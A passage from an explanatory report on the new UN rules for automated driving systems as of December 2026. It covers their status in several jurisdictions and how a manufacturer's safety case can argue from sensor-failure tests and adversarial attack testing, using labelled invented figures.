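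In June 2023, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted better explanations and examples of spoofing threats, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). In vehicle security, however, spoofing can mean forged messages as well as forged sensor signals.

### The rules for automated driving in December 2026

New international rules for automated driving systems make the safety case central, but they were not yet binding in early December 2026. The UN's vehicle forum approved two parallel sets on 24 June. One is draft regulation 185, for the countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada.

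In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to it. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

The global technical regulation takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency, says each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation. Sidley considered US adoption very unlikely and noted in March that the United States had no comparable federal regulation. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says US agencies pursued regulatory relief for manufacturers in the first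 half of the year.

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese government is drafting mandatory national standards for systems that drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. The European Union's existing regulation for automated driving limits approvals to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. A draft listed by Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law, would lift that limit first for automated parking.

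The UN rules require manufacturers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human. They must have an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report on safety after deployment. But Sidley found no numerical performance targets in the draft, and no requirement to use a particular technology. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs likewise describes the rules as relying more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

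A manufacturer may therefore use the redundancy argument, and the authority must judge whether the evidence supports it. An assessor who accepts a missing-camera test as evidence of resistance to camera attacks would not break any numerical limit. Regulation 155 remains the main regulation on cybersecurity, and the new rules are consistent with it, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT.

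### What a safety case can claim from failure tests

Failure tests can support a claim about a specific lost sensor, hazard and set of conditions, such as this one, with an invented figure: "With no camera input, the detector finds at least 98% of pedestrians within 30 m, in dry daylight, at the score threshold the vehicle uses." The claim also covers an attacker who blacks out the cameras in those conditions, because the detector receives the same input.

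The redundancy argument doesn't cover an attacker who leaves the cameras running. To cover such an attacker, the safety case needs results from attacks on the detector the company sells, by testers with full access to it. The tests should include the checks that discard false data, the merging rule and the planner, since a weakness in the detector may not cause a crash, and a weak merging rule may cancel the benefit of a strong detector.

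To multiply failure rates, the company also needs to analyze shared causes of failure, including weather, power, timing, calibration, shared software and objects that can deceive both sensors. If it can't rule out a shared cause, it should use a value of c well above 1 or not multiply the rates.

The risk from attacks belongs in a separate term, a · s. The company can support a low value of a with a feasibility rating and revise it if monitoring or new research reveals an easier attack. Attack tests give only a lower limit on s, because a better attack may exist. Unless the company can prove an upper limit for the attacks it considers, the cautious value of s is 1. In the invented example, using that value would double the rate of missed hazards from attacks to one in a million hours.
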